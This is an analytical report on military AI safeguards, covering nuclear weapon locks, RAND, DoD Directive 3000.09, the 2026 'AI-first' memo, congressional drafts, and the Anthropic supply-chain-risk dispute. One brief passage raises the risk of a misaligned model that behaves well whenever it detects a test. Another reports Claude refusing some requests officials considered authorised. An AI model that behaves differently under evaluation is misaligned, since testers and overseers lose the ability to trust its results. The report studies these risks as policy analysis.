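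The generals eventually accepted the locks because they could then place more nuclear weapons near the front line in Europe. Soviet troops who captured a locked weapon couldn't use it. The locks made each weapon less likely to go off without permission, but they also removed an obstacle to deploying more of them where fighting would start. This should worry defenders of assurance research, because it is the clearest historical example of assurance helping to get a dangerous weapon deployed.

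Officers also found ways around the locks, and in 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence?* reproduces an account by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, of a conversation with Robert McNamara, Kennedy's former defence secretary. McNamara believed he had secured the Minuteman missiles with locks, and was outraged when Blair told him that everyone knew the combination. Blair said it was eight zeros. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used that code to enable a Minuteman missile.

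### The other side of RAND's record

Critics can point to other RAND studies that supported the nuclear build-up. In the 1950s, RAND analysts warned that a Soviet first strike could destroy American bombers at their overseas bases. *The indelicate balance of nuclear modernization* (2016), on Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, says these warnings helped shape America's strategy and arsenal throughout the Cold War.

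The effect on safety isn't obvious, though. The analysts wanted the Air Force to disperse and protect its bombers, and a country whose bombers can survive an attack has less reason to launch them at the first alarm. But people could use the same reasoning to ask for more weapons. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, written in 1960 after he had worked at RAND, Schelling presented the danger of accidental war partly as a reason to have both forces that could survive an attack and "a broad range of deterrent capabilities".

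RAND's study of the hydrogen bomb is more troubling. *Scientists At War*, Fred Kaplan's article in American Heritage, describes how four analysts began work on it in December 1951. They drew circles to represent the area each bomb would destroy, laid them over maps, and found that 55 large bombs would wipe out the 50 biggest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Jim Lipp, who studied the bomb's use on a European battlefield, found that nearly two million people would die even in the best case. After three weeks he was so distressed that he left the project.

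The other three agreed, almost without discussion, that the US had to build the bomb before the Soviet Union did. They took their findings to Washington, where one of them briefed the secretaries of defense and state. RAND didn't cause the hydrogen bomb, since scientists at Los Alamos already had a workable design. The study also produced a powerful argument for restraint. One of the three, Bernard Brodie, concluded that bombing Soviet cities would amount to national suicide, and began to consider using the bomb against Soviet armies instead.

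This history bears on the fear of capture, that researchers will soften their advice because they depend on officials for access. RAND did depend on officials. The Atomic Energy Commission refused RAND's analysts the clearances they needed to study nuclear weapons until LeMay pressured it to relent in 1947. But nobody had to threaten the hydrogen bomb team, because the analyst most disturbed by the work left and those who could accept the weapon stayed to advise on it.

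Such a process can produce biased advice even if everyone involved is honest. The people who remain may still press for safeguards, as Iklé did, but they will tend to propose ones that officials can accept. For example, RAND's best-known safety study recommended putting locks on the bombs rather than reducing their number.

The risk of capture has to be weighed against the risk that a researcher without access may give poor advice. Iklé could identify a weakness in the military's procedures because he was allowed to study them. His career also shows that someone can gain influence this way without giving up an interest in restraint. He later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then became under secretary of defense for policy. In that post he pushed to send anti-aircraft missiles to Afghan rebels, so he did not always use his influence for caution.

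### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

The locks suggest that a trusted researcher can get the department to consider a safeguard, but that people with more power may have to make the department adopt it and then keep checking it. Congress and the president forced the department to adopt the locks. If researchers persuade only the department's own officials, the department may drop the rule when it becomes inconvenient.

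AI is a harder problem in other ways. Engineers can test whether a lock does its one job, but nobody can fit a neural network with a comparable device that blocks every harmful action and allows the useful ones. A lock also stops unauthorised people from using a weapon, whereas a misaligned AI system could do harm after an authorised officer switched it on for a legitimate purpose.

Nuclear weapons spend almost all their time in storage or on alert, so a lock on them rarely delays anyone. Armed forces want to use AI every day, and a check that adds ten minutes to each decision would constantly annoy its users and give them much more reason to bypass it. Companies also own and update many of the AI models, whereas the government controlled the design of its nuclear weapons.

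In 1971 the US offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union, which declined because it preferred to have people watch other people. Soldiers, the KGB and political officers all helped control Soviet weapons. Rivals can want the same protection but use different methods, so American research on AI safety might be useful to China even if China never copies an American test.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

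The department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Scharre led the group that wrote the 2012 version as a Pentagon official, which shows that a person who cares about the risks can change policy from inside the department. He joined CNAS later, so his role doesn't show that think tanks can change policy.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department must test weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt from that review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need. Flournoy adds that commanders must use AI-enabled weapons in ways that fit the model's training and the rules for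 each operation.

None of this bans weapons that choose their own targets. An officer could exercise judgment by deciding that such a weapon was suitable for a certain area and time, then letting it select what to attack. Scharre told Rodriguez that keeping a person "in the loop" isn't official policy, although senior officers often talk as if it were.

People outside the department can make the same mistake. In *National Security & Defense*, a talk at an AI safety event, Kelly (2025) said the directive ensures "meaningful human control". That phrase comes from the wider debate about autonomous weapons and is stricter than the directive's own wording. Safety language can therefore help legitimise a weapon by making its rules sound tougher than they are.

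Researchers had a clearer part in the 2023 revision. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Scharre wrote CNAS's 2021 study of confidence-building measures. Horowitz joined the department in 2022 and ran the office that revised the directive. CSET hopes its own staff will take this route into government. Public records don't show which rules would have been weaker if someone else had held Horowitz's job.

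### The 2020 principles and the Political Declaration

The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers that Eric Schmidt then chaired, proposed five principles for military AI in October 2019. The department adopted them in February 2020. Under them, its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. This means that people should use judgment and remain answerable for their decisions, limit unintended bias, and be able to examine how a system was built. The department should test each system for a defined use and be able to switch it off if it misbehaves.

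This is the best-documented case of outside advice becoming policy, because anyone can compare the board's proposal with what the department adopted. But the board included technology executives and was not a group of independent safety researchers, and Schmidt wanted the US to compete harder in AI. The principles also set no limit on how often a system may fail and no penalty for ignoring them. Three years later, Flournoy wrote that the department's work to put them into practice was "still in its infancy".

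The US then tried to spread similar rules abroad. It launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Governments that endorse it promise to review the legality of their weapons, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, train the people who use AI, and test systems throughout their life cycles. The declaration is not legally binding. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

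The first version also called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons. The revised version left out that passage, the one most relevant to preventing a catastrophe. Horowitz and Scharre had suggested a similar commitment in their 2021 study, along with an agreement on how armed forces should handle encounters between autonomous vehicles. Biden and Xi made a statement in 2024 supporting human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but many other people had proposed this, and no public record shows that either government took the idea from CNAS.

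CNAS's other documented contributions to the declaration came after the declaration was launched. In one commentary, its researchers warned that the declaration "could easily die on the vine" without significant American effort. In another, they urged the American and Chinese governments to go beyond separate statements and develop shared confidence-building measures. CNAS lists both commentaries on its project page. They show that its researchers publicly pressed for stronger safeguards, but not that officials acted on what they wrote.

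Critics think broad principles can do harm by reassuring people too easily. The complaint is old. In the early 1960s, Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* described readers who were almost complacent because they believed the military had "fail safe" techniques. Other readers pointed to about 50 known weapons failures and asked whether the country should have such an enormous arsenal. Research on fail-safe techniques can make an accident less likely, but it can also make that question easier to avoid.

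The reply is that a published rule gives people something to enforce. A tester can ask for evidence that a system meets it, and a member of Congress can ask why the department made an exception. Before the department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, an official who objected to an autonomous weapon had no comparable directive to cite. This reply is strongest for rules that name a procedure and the person responsible for it, as that directive does. It is weaker for the 2020 principles, because two officials can disagree about whether a system is "reliable" without either being wrong.

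### What assurance research found missing

The most practical case for this research concerns testing. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) examined how the department tests AI and autonomous systems, from first designs to live trials, and found that testers lacked some basic information and tools.

Testers may not know that a system contains AI. Suppose a contractor supplies a radar that uses a neural network to filter out background noise. If the testers think it is ordinary software, they may never check how it responds to conditions missing from its training data. CNAS wanted contracts to require companies to share how they designed a system and to identify the parts that use hard-to-test kinds of AI. It also advised the department to look for characteristics that make a system hard to test rather than rely on a broad definition of AI, which would cover decades-old automation that engineers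 already understand.

CNAS also found that testers couldn't measure the 2020 principles as written. They can't test for "equitability", for example, without first deciding what counts as passing. CNAS therefore asked the officials who write the principles to work with engineers on turning them into performance targets. For a target-recognition system, that could mean limiting the share of ambulances it mistakes for military trucks in fog. CNAS thought testers should share examples of what worked, since they have learned this over many years for crewed aircraft but not for AI.

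CNAS also proposed common simulations, including models of enemy threats, for the department and its contractors. Programmes often develop their own, which wastes money and may leave them with tools that nobody has properly checked. CNAS wanted the people who would use a system to work with its designers from the start, when mistakes are cheapest to fix. It also wanted testers to keep revising what they measure, because a model can score well on a technical test and still be of little use on a mission.

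These proposals are sensible and address real causes of accidents. They do less about the problem raised in *Off Target*, a misaligned model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Finding such a fault requires knowing that the system contains AI, but that knowledge isn't enough.

### Does better testing mostly help the department move faster?

CNAS said openly that good testing can help adoption. It warned that an AI system may learn effective but unfamiliar tactics, and that people may be slower to adopt the system if they can't understand its tactics. For example, in a military research programme called Air Combat Evolution, expert test pilots could take control from an AI pilot. The Federation of American Scientists reports that they often did so too early because they distrusted the AI's tactics.

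Removing that distrust is good only if the distrust is unjustified. Better explanations would prevent needless interruptions if the AI was flying safely, but the pilots' suspicion was a useful safeguard if it had learned a tactic that would fail against a real enemy. Research that sets out to build trust may therefore be harmful, while research that helps pilots tell good behaviour from bad would be useful in both cases.

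CNAS also recommended changing the safety rules for tests. No pilot dies when an uncrewed aircraft crashes, so rules written for crewed aircraft can be stricter than necessary. Looser rules would let engineers run more trials and find more faults. They could also simply shorten the time before a system enters service.

Critics can fairly ask whether testing could stop an unsafe system, because none of the main recommendations in *Safe and Effective* would give testers the power to block one. The Federation of American Scientists memo goes further, calling for safety thresholds during purchasing and tests before the department awards a contract. It also proposes adding $10 million to a $10 million budget for testing and research, partly from $500 million set aside for AI at the combatant commands. The doubled budget would still be only 4% of that $500 million. But the memo also presents testing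 as a way to make rapid buying more reliable, so tests that delay bad systems could also speed up the purchase of good ones.

Flournoy argued that the Pentagon must "accelerate—not slow" its adoption of responsible AI, because China might otherwise gain a much stronger military. She thinks safeguards make this speed possible, because if an AI system caused a disaster on the battlefield, soldiers would stop trusting it and lawmakers might suspend or ban its use. She therefore called for more money for safety research, and wanted companies to reveal where their training data came from and the department to treat its principles as design requirements.

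Her argument gives officials who care only about military power a reason to pay for safety. But it also supports part of the critics' case. If an accident would lead Congress to halt a programme, testing that prevents the accident keeps the programme going. That is good if the system is fairly safe or if a rival would field something worse anyway, but less so if testing misses a rare catastrophic accident and prevents the small ones that might have warned of it. Still, few people would want to rely on fatal accidents as warnings, and during a war even a serious accident might not halt the programme.

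Readers also have a reason to examine Flournoy's advice closely. Her article describes a drone made by Shield AI and missile-warning software made by Rhombus Power, and she discloses that she has advised both companies, which could benefit from faster adoption. This doesn't show that money shaped her views, and some of the requirements she proposed would add to suppliers' costs. Because donors funded CNAS's project, the department couldn't end it by cancelling a contract, but the researchers still needed officials to meet them and share information.

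The hardest practical problem with Flournoy's proposal is timing. She wanted the department to adopt AI faster, but she also wrote that few of its staff understood AI well enough to govern or test it. Hiring and training people who do would take years, while a commander can start using a commercial model much sooner. She recommended building up this staff and speeding up adoption together, but did not say whether adoption should wait if the testers weren't ready.

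## Have the department's AI safeguards held since 2025?

The department adopted Directive 3000.09 and the 2020 principles when its leaders wanted such rules. Researchers can claim to have made military AI safer only if the rules they helped write also survive leaders who find them inconvenient. Since 2025 the department's leaders have put speed first.

### The strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent to senior leaders on 9 January. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes it as one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day. Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" force and described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He also wrote of "the AI arms race", the kind of language Scharre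 had advised governments to avoid.

Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's work on AI, to get suppliers' newest models into use within 30 days of their public release. Meeting that deadline is now a main criterion for buying models. Updating quickly can improve safety, because newer models often make fewer mistakes and may fix flaws in older ones. But a new model can behave very differently from the one that testers examined.

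A test by the evaluation firm Vals AI, reported in NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, shows how much versions of a model can differ. Researchers showed models satellite images and asked them to mark military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses, while its successor Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 44% to 13%. Test results from the old version would have been of little use to a unit that switched to the new one.

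The memorandum also treats testing as a possible obstacle. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification", along with contracting, hiring and data sharing, among the areas in which the department must remove "blockers". He wanted officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can now waive any requirement not set by statute. It could waive a duplicate security form, or a test of how a system performs in bad weather. Nothing in the memorandum requires the board to publish its decisions, so outsiders may never learn which requirements it waived.

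Contracts for AI services had to include "any lawful use" terms within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. Under the heading "Responsible AI", Hegseth told the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" or with usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He also ordered the AI office to align all the department's existing AI guidance with the memorandum.

Officials must track how quickly they deploy AI, how many people use it and how much it helps with missions. Decisions about future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact. The memorandum does not require officials to count accidents, near misses or failed tests. Serious failures might show up as poor mission results, but a rare fault probably would not. A programme manager who delays a system to look for rare faults will score worse on speed.

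The department argues for speed partly as a way to win. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The department also argues that speed helps it learn. Troops who try a system early can report its faults within days, and engineers can then correct them. This second argument is good for software that drafts reports, but poor for a weapon whose first serious failure could kill people, or for a system that fails only in conditions that an exercise does not reproduce.

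Flournoy had asked for faster adoption together with better testing, but the memorandum contains much about adopting AI faster and little about testing it better. Hegseth may not have taken any of it from think tanks. Still, it fits critics' warning that officials would welcome help with speed and ignore the cautions that came with it.

### The directive, the principles and the testers

The memorandum neither mentions nor cancels Directive 3000.09 or the 2020 principles. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version of the directive as the latest. On 5 June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It gave the department 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego.

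A week later Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the danger to American troops and allies. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. Checking for those three changes is a sensible way to tell whether a revision weakens the directive.

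Revising the directive would not necessarily weaken it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) approved of the part of the plan that puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that the update would matter only if it changed the definition of an autonomous weapon, because people still think of drones when the important decisions may happen in software. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also favoured an update over a complete rewrite. The new version was still pending when Tan was writing in late July, and it is unclear whether the department met its 90-day deadline of 3 September.

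It is also unclear how much the directive restrained anyone before 2025. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office that revised it, confirmed before the revision that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review for autonomous weapons, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department was still saying little about reviews nine months after the 2023 version took effect. The prospect of a review may have discouraged people from proposing risky weapons, or the armed forces may have had nothing ready that needed one. In the second case, the directive lasted through its first decade partly because it didn't block anything the armed forces were ready to do.

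The 2020 principles now depend heavily on the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which requires any AI in a weapon to be consistent with them. If the revised directive keeps that requirement, the principles will still apply to weapons. They have less protection in other software, such as programs that help plan a campaign, because the AI office must make its guidance fit Hegseth's memorandum.

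In April 2026 the military also approved, without announcing it, a new version of its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg News obtained the document and described it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report carried by NDTV. According to the doctrine, a person currently starts each action, but in future systems AI will start the action and a person will monitor it. The doctrine adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The department published some earlier versions online but has not released this one, although it is unclassified.

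The same document has new material on reducing harm to civilians. It warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Joint Staff said the AI chapter and the civilian-harm material were key updates that took several years to produce. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This can be consistent with the AI chapter, which is about the future. The document was approved a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Nobody has shown that AI caused that strike, but the civilian-harm material is supposed to prevent mistakes of that kind.

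Testing rules also need people to carry them out. The department's 2027 budget request would cut funding for the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress established the office by law in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether the weapon worked in realistic conditions. A secretary cannot abolish the office alone, and Congress can reject the proposed cut.

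The Political Declaration cannot make up for weaker rules at home, because each government that endorsed it has to carry it out through its own policies. For the US, those policies are mainly the directive, the principles and the testing system.

### What Congress has tried to put into law

Congress sets policy for the department and authorises its spending in a yearly defence authorization act. The House and Senate armed services committees' versions for fiscal year 2026 would have required the department to bring in commercial AI, develop a framework for governing AI, and set up teams to manage and assess its models, according to INSS's *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*. Requiring the department to set up a team is useful, but it leaves the department to decide how safe a model has to be.

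The Senate committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 goes much further. The Arms Control Association reports that it would turn the directive's review process into law and require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive that has never been clearly defined. The senators therefore added practical requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system must have a fail-safe that restores manual control and keep records of how it selected targets.

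The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, the information that Hegseth's measures leave out. The operational test office would have to make sure that weapons work against an enemy that adapts, which would be difficult with a third of its budget. The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to forbid in a separate bill.

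This step was bipartisan, since most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. But the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons, urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology, and proposed a command for robotic and autonomous systems, so it was not rejecting the department's direction.

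None of it was law by mid-November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House had passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed, and the bill had not come up again. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so he could try again, but the department would still be without the new rules for many more months.

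The department has moved faster. In a memo published on 3 December, it set milestones for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. It also wants Congress to give the command some purchasing powers, though support in Congress looks doubtful.

### The dispute with Anthropic

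Developers' terms of use are also safeguards. Think tanks did not write Anthropic's terms, but the dispute over them shows how the department treats a limit that someone refuses to drop.

Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that mass surveillance would threaten privacy and that current frontier models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept all lawful uses. His officials also had a practical complaint about Claude's refusals. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on a conservative site that sympathises with the department, reports that the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence.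 Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work, but kept the two limits. Officials then became more worried that Claude might fail them when they needed it, after a disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad.

Talks broke down in February 2026. Hegseth publicly declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March. The company sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

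In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government under the first law, which defines a supply chain risk narrowly as an adversary that might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

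The department continued to replace Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of 11 September, the department expected to have moved all its classified AI work to other suppliers' models by October.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department under the second law, which covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that officials considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that whether the law applies depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". The majority also rejected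 the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing its contract terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Congress had meant the law to cover a supplier that was open about its restrictions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its main arguments, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), were that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the company in a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and found reasons afterwards,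 and that developers would stop building in safeguards if any limit the department disliked could get them excluded. They also noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model for its cybersecurity skills.

*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) describes a filing in support of the Pentagon from a think tank aligned with Trump, which cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI. On 18 November the government told the court that the case raised no legal question broad enough to justify a rehearing. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

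While the September ruling stands, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it on department work. Other federal agencies can still buy it. Amazon's cloud service for government began offering Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved public-sector cybersecurity teams around the start of December, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

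OpenAI kept its business with the department and says it kept similar limits. In July it said its contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the department accepted in one contract much of what it had rejected in another. This could support Lin's view that the department was punishing a critic, but it could also mean that OpenAI agreed to wording that left officials with more control. A ban that applies only where law or policy already forbids something would weaken if the department relaxed its policy.

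Since October, Anthropic's published rules have forbidden customers to use Claude to build targeting software, but this did not stop Claude Opus 5.5 from readily marking targets when asked in the Vals AI tests. Shown satellite photographs of Minab, it marked the school as a military target in 69% of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was adding safeguards. The tests support its claim that such models are too unreliable to choose targets.

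### Have laws lasted better than guidance?

The Barrier Removal Board's powers are the clearest reason to prefer statutes. The board can remove a requirement in the department's guidance at a monthly meeting, but only Congress can change one that it has enacted. The difference matters more under "any lawful use" terms. Once a supplier has given up its own limits, only the law and the department's rules restrict how commanders use its AI, and the department can rewrite its rules.

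The evidence since 2025 mostly fits this, but there isn't much of it. Nearly all the safeguards that researchers helped write were guidance, and the senators' attempt to make some of them law has not succeeded. We therefore can't compare how well a strong AI statute and the directive held up over the same period. Congress also tends to legislate on matters that already have wide support. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would probably last whether it was law or guidance, because hardly anyone in Washington wants to break it.

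The Anthropic cases show how much a law's wording matters, and that a broad statute can be used to remove a safeguard as well as protect one. The department treated the company as a supply chain risk under two statutes. It lost under the one that refers to adversaries and won under the one that refers to any person. Congress wrote the second statute to protect the government from unreliable suppliers, and two judges read it as letting the department exclude a company over safety limits the company had openly declared.

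Laws can also lose their force without being repealed. The test office would still exist after a two-thirds cut, but it could examine far fewer systems. The most durable safeguard would probably be a specific, funded legal duty with regular reports to Congress, so that someone outside the department notices when it lapses. The repository of failures in the Senate draft comes close to this, if Congress funds it and can see its contents.

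Guidance does have one advantage, which is that the department can change it without waiting for Congress. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in 2023, and a future secretary could tighten it again just as quickly. The Senate has struggled even to start debating this year's bill, so researchers who had worked only on legislation might have achieved nothing over the past decade.

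### Did the research achieve anything lasting?

Critics can point out that the safeguards depended on officials who supported them. When those officials left, their successors treated testing as a possible obstacle, asked for far less money for the main test office and received orders to loosen the directive, all within about six months. The change did not hurt research on faster adoption, because the new leaders wanted adoption even more. If that is the usual pattern, the department will keep using research that helps it move faster even after it drops the safeguards that slow it down.

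Defenders can reply that things would have been worse without the research. The president ordered an update to the directive instead of cancelling it. Gallego could ask precise questions because the directive had named the procedures that were at risk. The senators who wanted a law started from the directive's central phrase and review process, and Republicans accepted both. Officials still tell reporters that people make every targeting decision, which suggests that others expect this of them.

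This reply is convincing about Congress, where tested wording probably saved time and made agreement easier. Researchers deserve only part of the credit, since officials wrote the directive and senators could have drafted something else. The reply is weaker about the department itself. The best evidence would be a weapon that officials stopped or changed because of a review, but the department has said too little about its reviews for outsiders to find one. The old wording may also survive because it forbids so little.

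Hegseth's memorandum is less than a year old, and some of its effects will take longer to appear. For now, the critics have the stronger argument about what happens inside the department. The defenders' best evidence is a Senate draft that expires on 3 January unless Congress acts.

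## How much does the research change, and does the kind of research matter?

A study that officials ignore can't speed up adoption or secure a safeguard, so the critics' and defenders' arguments both depend on how much influence the research has. Think tanks regularly announce their successes, but few outsiders have tried to check them.

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, a 2021 review of groups concerned with humanity's long-term future, Nuño Sempere listed the questions that someone would have to answer before quantifying CSET's effect, including how likely CSET was to do harm and whether its work would help to prevent arms races or make them worse. He gave no number for either. He called his understanding of CSET's influence fuzzy and warned readers against basing real decisions on his reviews.

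Sempere read seven testimonies to Congress and its advisory bodies that CSET credited to its team, though two of the witnesses gave a different employer. He found them thoughtful and mostly careful, but he couldn't tell whether they had changed any policy. He doubted that they had done harm, because the Trump administration seemed likely to punish China anyway and expert advice on how to do it was unlikely to make things worse. He also noticed that CSET's papers on computer chips and on attracting foreign talent accepted the idea of an "AI race" with China, although he thought both kinds of work were probably good.

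In the end he relied on the funder's judgment, expecting the work to be valuable because Open Philanthropy had renewed its support for CSET. Without the renewal he would still have guessed that it was valuable, but been unsure whether it was a better use of money than the alternatives. Deferring to a funder is a sensible way to choose between charities if the funder knows things that outsiders don't. It can't help settle this dispute, because critics think the funder made a mistake.

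Sempere also pointed out that CSET could grow quickly because it did not look for staff who shared its donors' outlook. We can therefore learn little from the donors' fear of catastrophe about what a particular CSET analyst wants the military to do.

In one testimony he read, the witness argued that export controls on the machines used to make AI chips might make a difference. The US imposed such controls in October 2022, the year after his review, so the review could not take account of what is now the best-documented case of CSET's influence.

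### Recommendations that became law

A resemblance between a report and a law is weak evidence of influence, but matching text is much stronger because two groups working separately rarely write the same clause. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, included draft legislation in its reports, and Congress passed some of it word for word, according to a CNBC article reposted by Newsio (2022). One year's defence authorization act also included $75 million to carry out the commission's recommendations.

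The commission worked hard for this. While the bill for fiscal year 2021 was pending, the commission (NSCAI) told Congress that the bill contained some of the commission's recommendations. Schmidt said he and his colleagues had spent weeks meeting senators, representatives and their staff to help them revise a defence bill, MeriTalk reported. After its final report came out in 2021, the commission planned to spend six months getting specific proposals into the next act, according to Defense Daily.

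The next act did require reporting on the commission's recommendations. ETO AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247* describes a duty to report on the recommendations for the department, anything the department was doing about them, and the cost of each activity. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* lists this duty alongside permission to study shared stores of data for training military AI. An official can meet the reporting requirement without following the recommendations, but Congress at least learns what has happened.

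Most of this influence favoured adoption. In NSCAI's *Final Report*, the executive director thanked members of Congress and their staff for working closely with the commission to "accelerate our government's adoption of AI". Congress was legislating on safeguards in the same period. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* reports that the act required the Defense Department to assess how it could apply ethical standards when it bought AI, and let the secretary of defense set up a steering committee to keep the US military technologically superior. The summary did not trace either provision to the commission.

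The commission's record is closer to an upper limit on what think tanks can achieve than to a typical result. Congress created it and asked for its advice. Government agencies lent it staff and gave it classified briefings, which an ordinary research centre can't count on. Legislators who set up a commission to keep the US ahead in AI presumably already intended to act, so they might have passed similar measures without its drafts.

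Both the commission and its opponents had reasons to make its influence look large. EPIC's *Playing Both Sides*, an article by a privacy group that wants stronger limits on government AI, criticized the commission for boasting on Twitter that it had affected legislation almost immediately. Claims from either side therefore need checking, and the matching text is better evidence of the commission's influence.

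Other organisations' claims are weaker, because the yearly defence bill has so many AI provisions that almost any group can find one that looks like its own idea. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened through that bill, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, so groups of every kind write proposals for it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026. Many were meant to speed up adoption, while others required the department to write standards. ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* counted 37 AI-related sections in the act, which also covered the State Department and the intelligence agencies.

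Within days of the president signing the FY26 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, published *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA* (2025), a list of provisions that its publications had focused on that year. The list shows that the institute and Congress wanted some of the same things, but the institute may have had no effect on any of the provisions.

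Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) is more candid. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, observed that section 1533 of the act, on how the department assesses models, closely reflected its own research but also reflected a priority in the AI Action Plan, in which the White House had told the department to refine its rules for responsible AI. Apollo wrote its memorandum on testing frontier AI for national security to help officials carry out that plan. The memorandum may have improved the details, but the White House had already asked for the work.

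### The chip controls of October 2022

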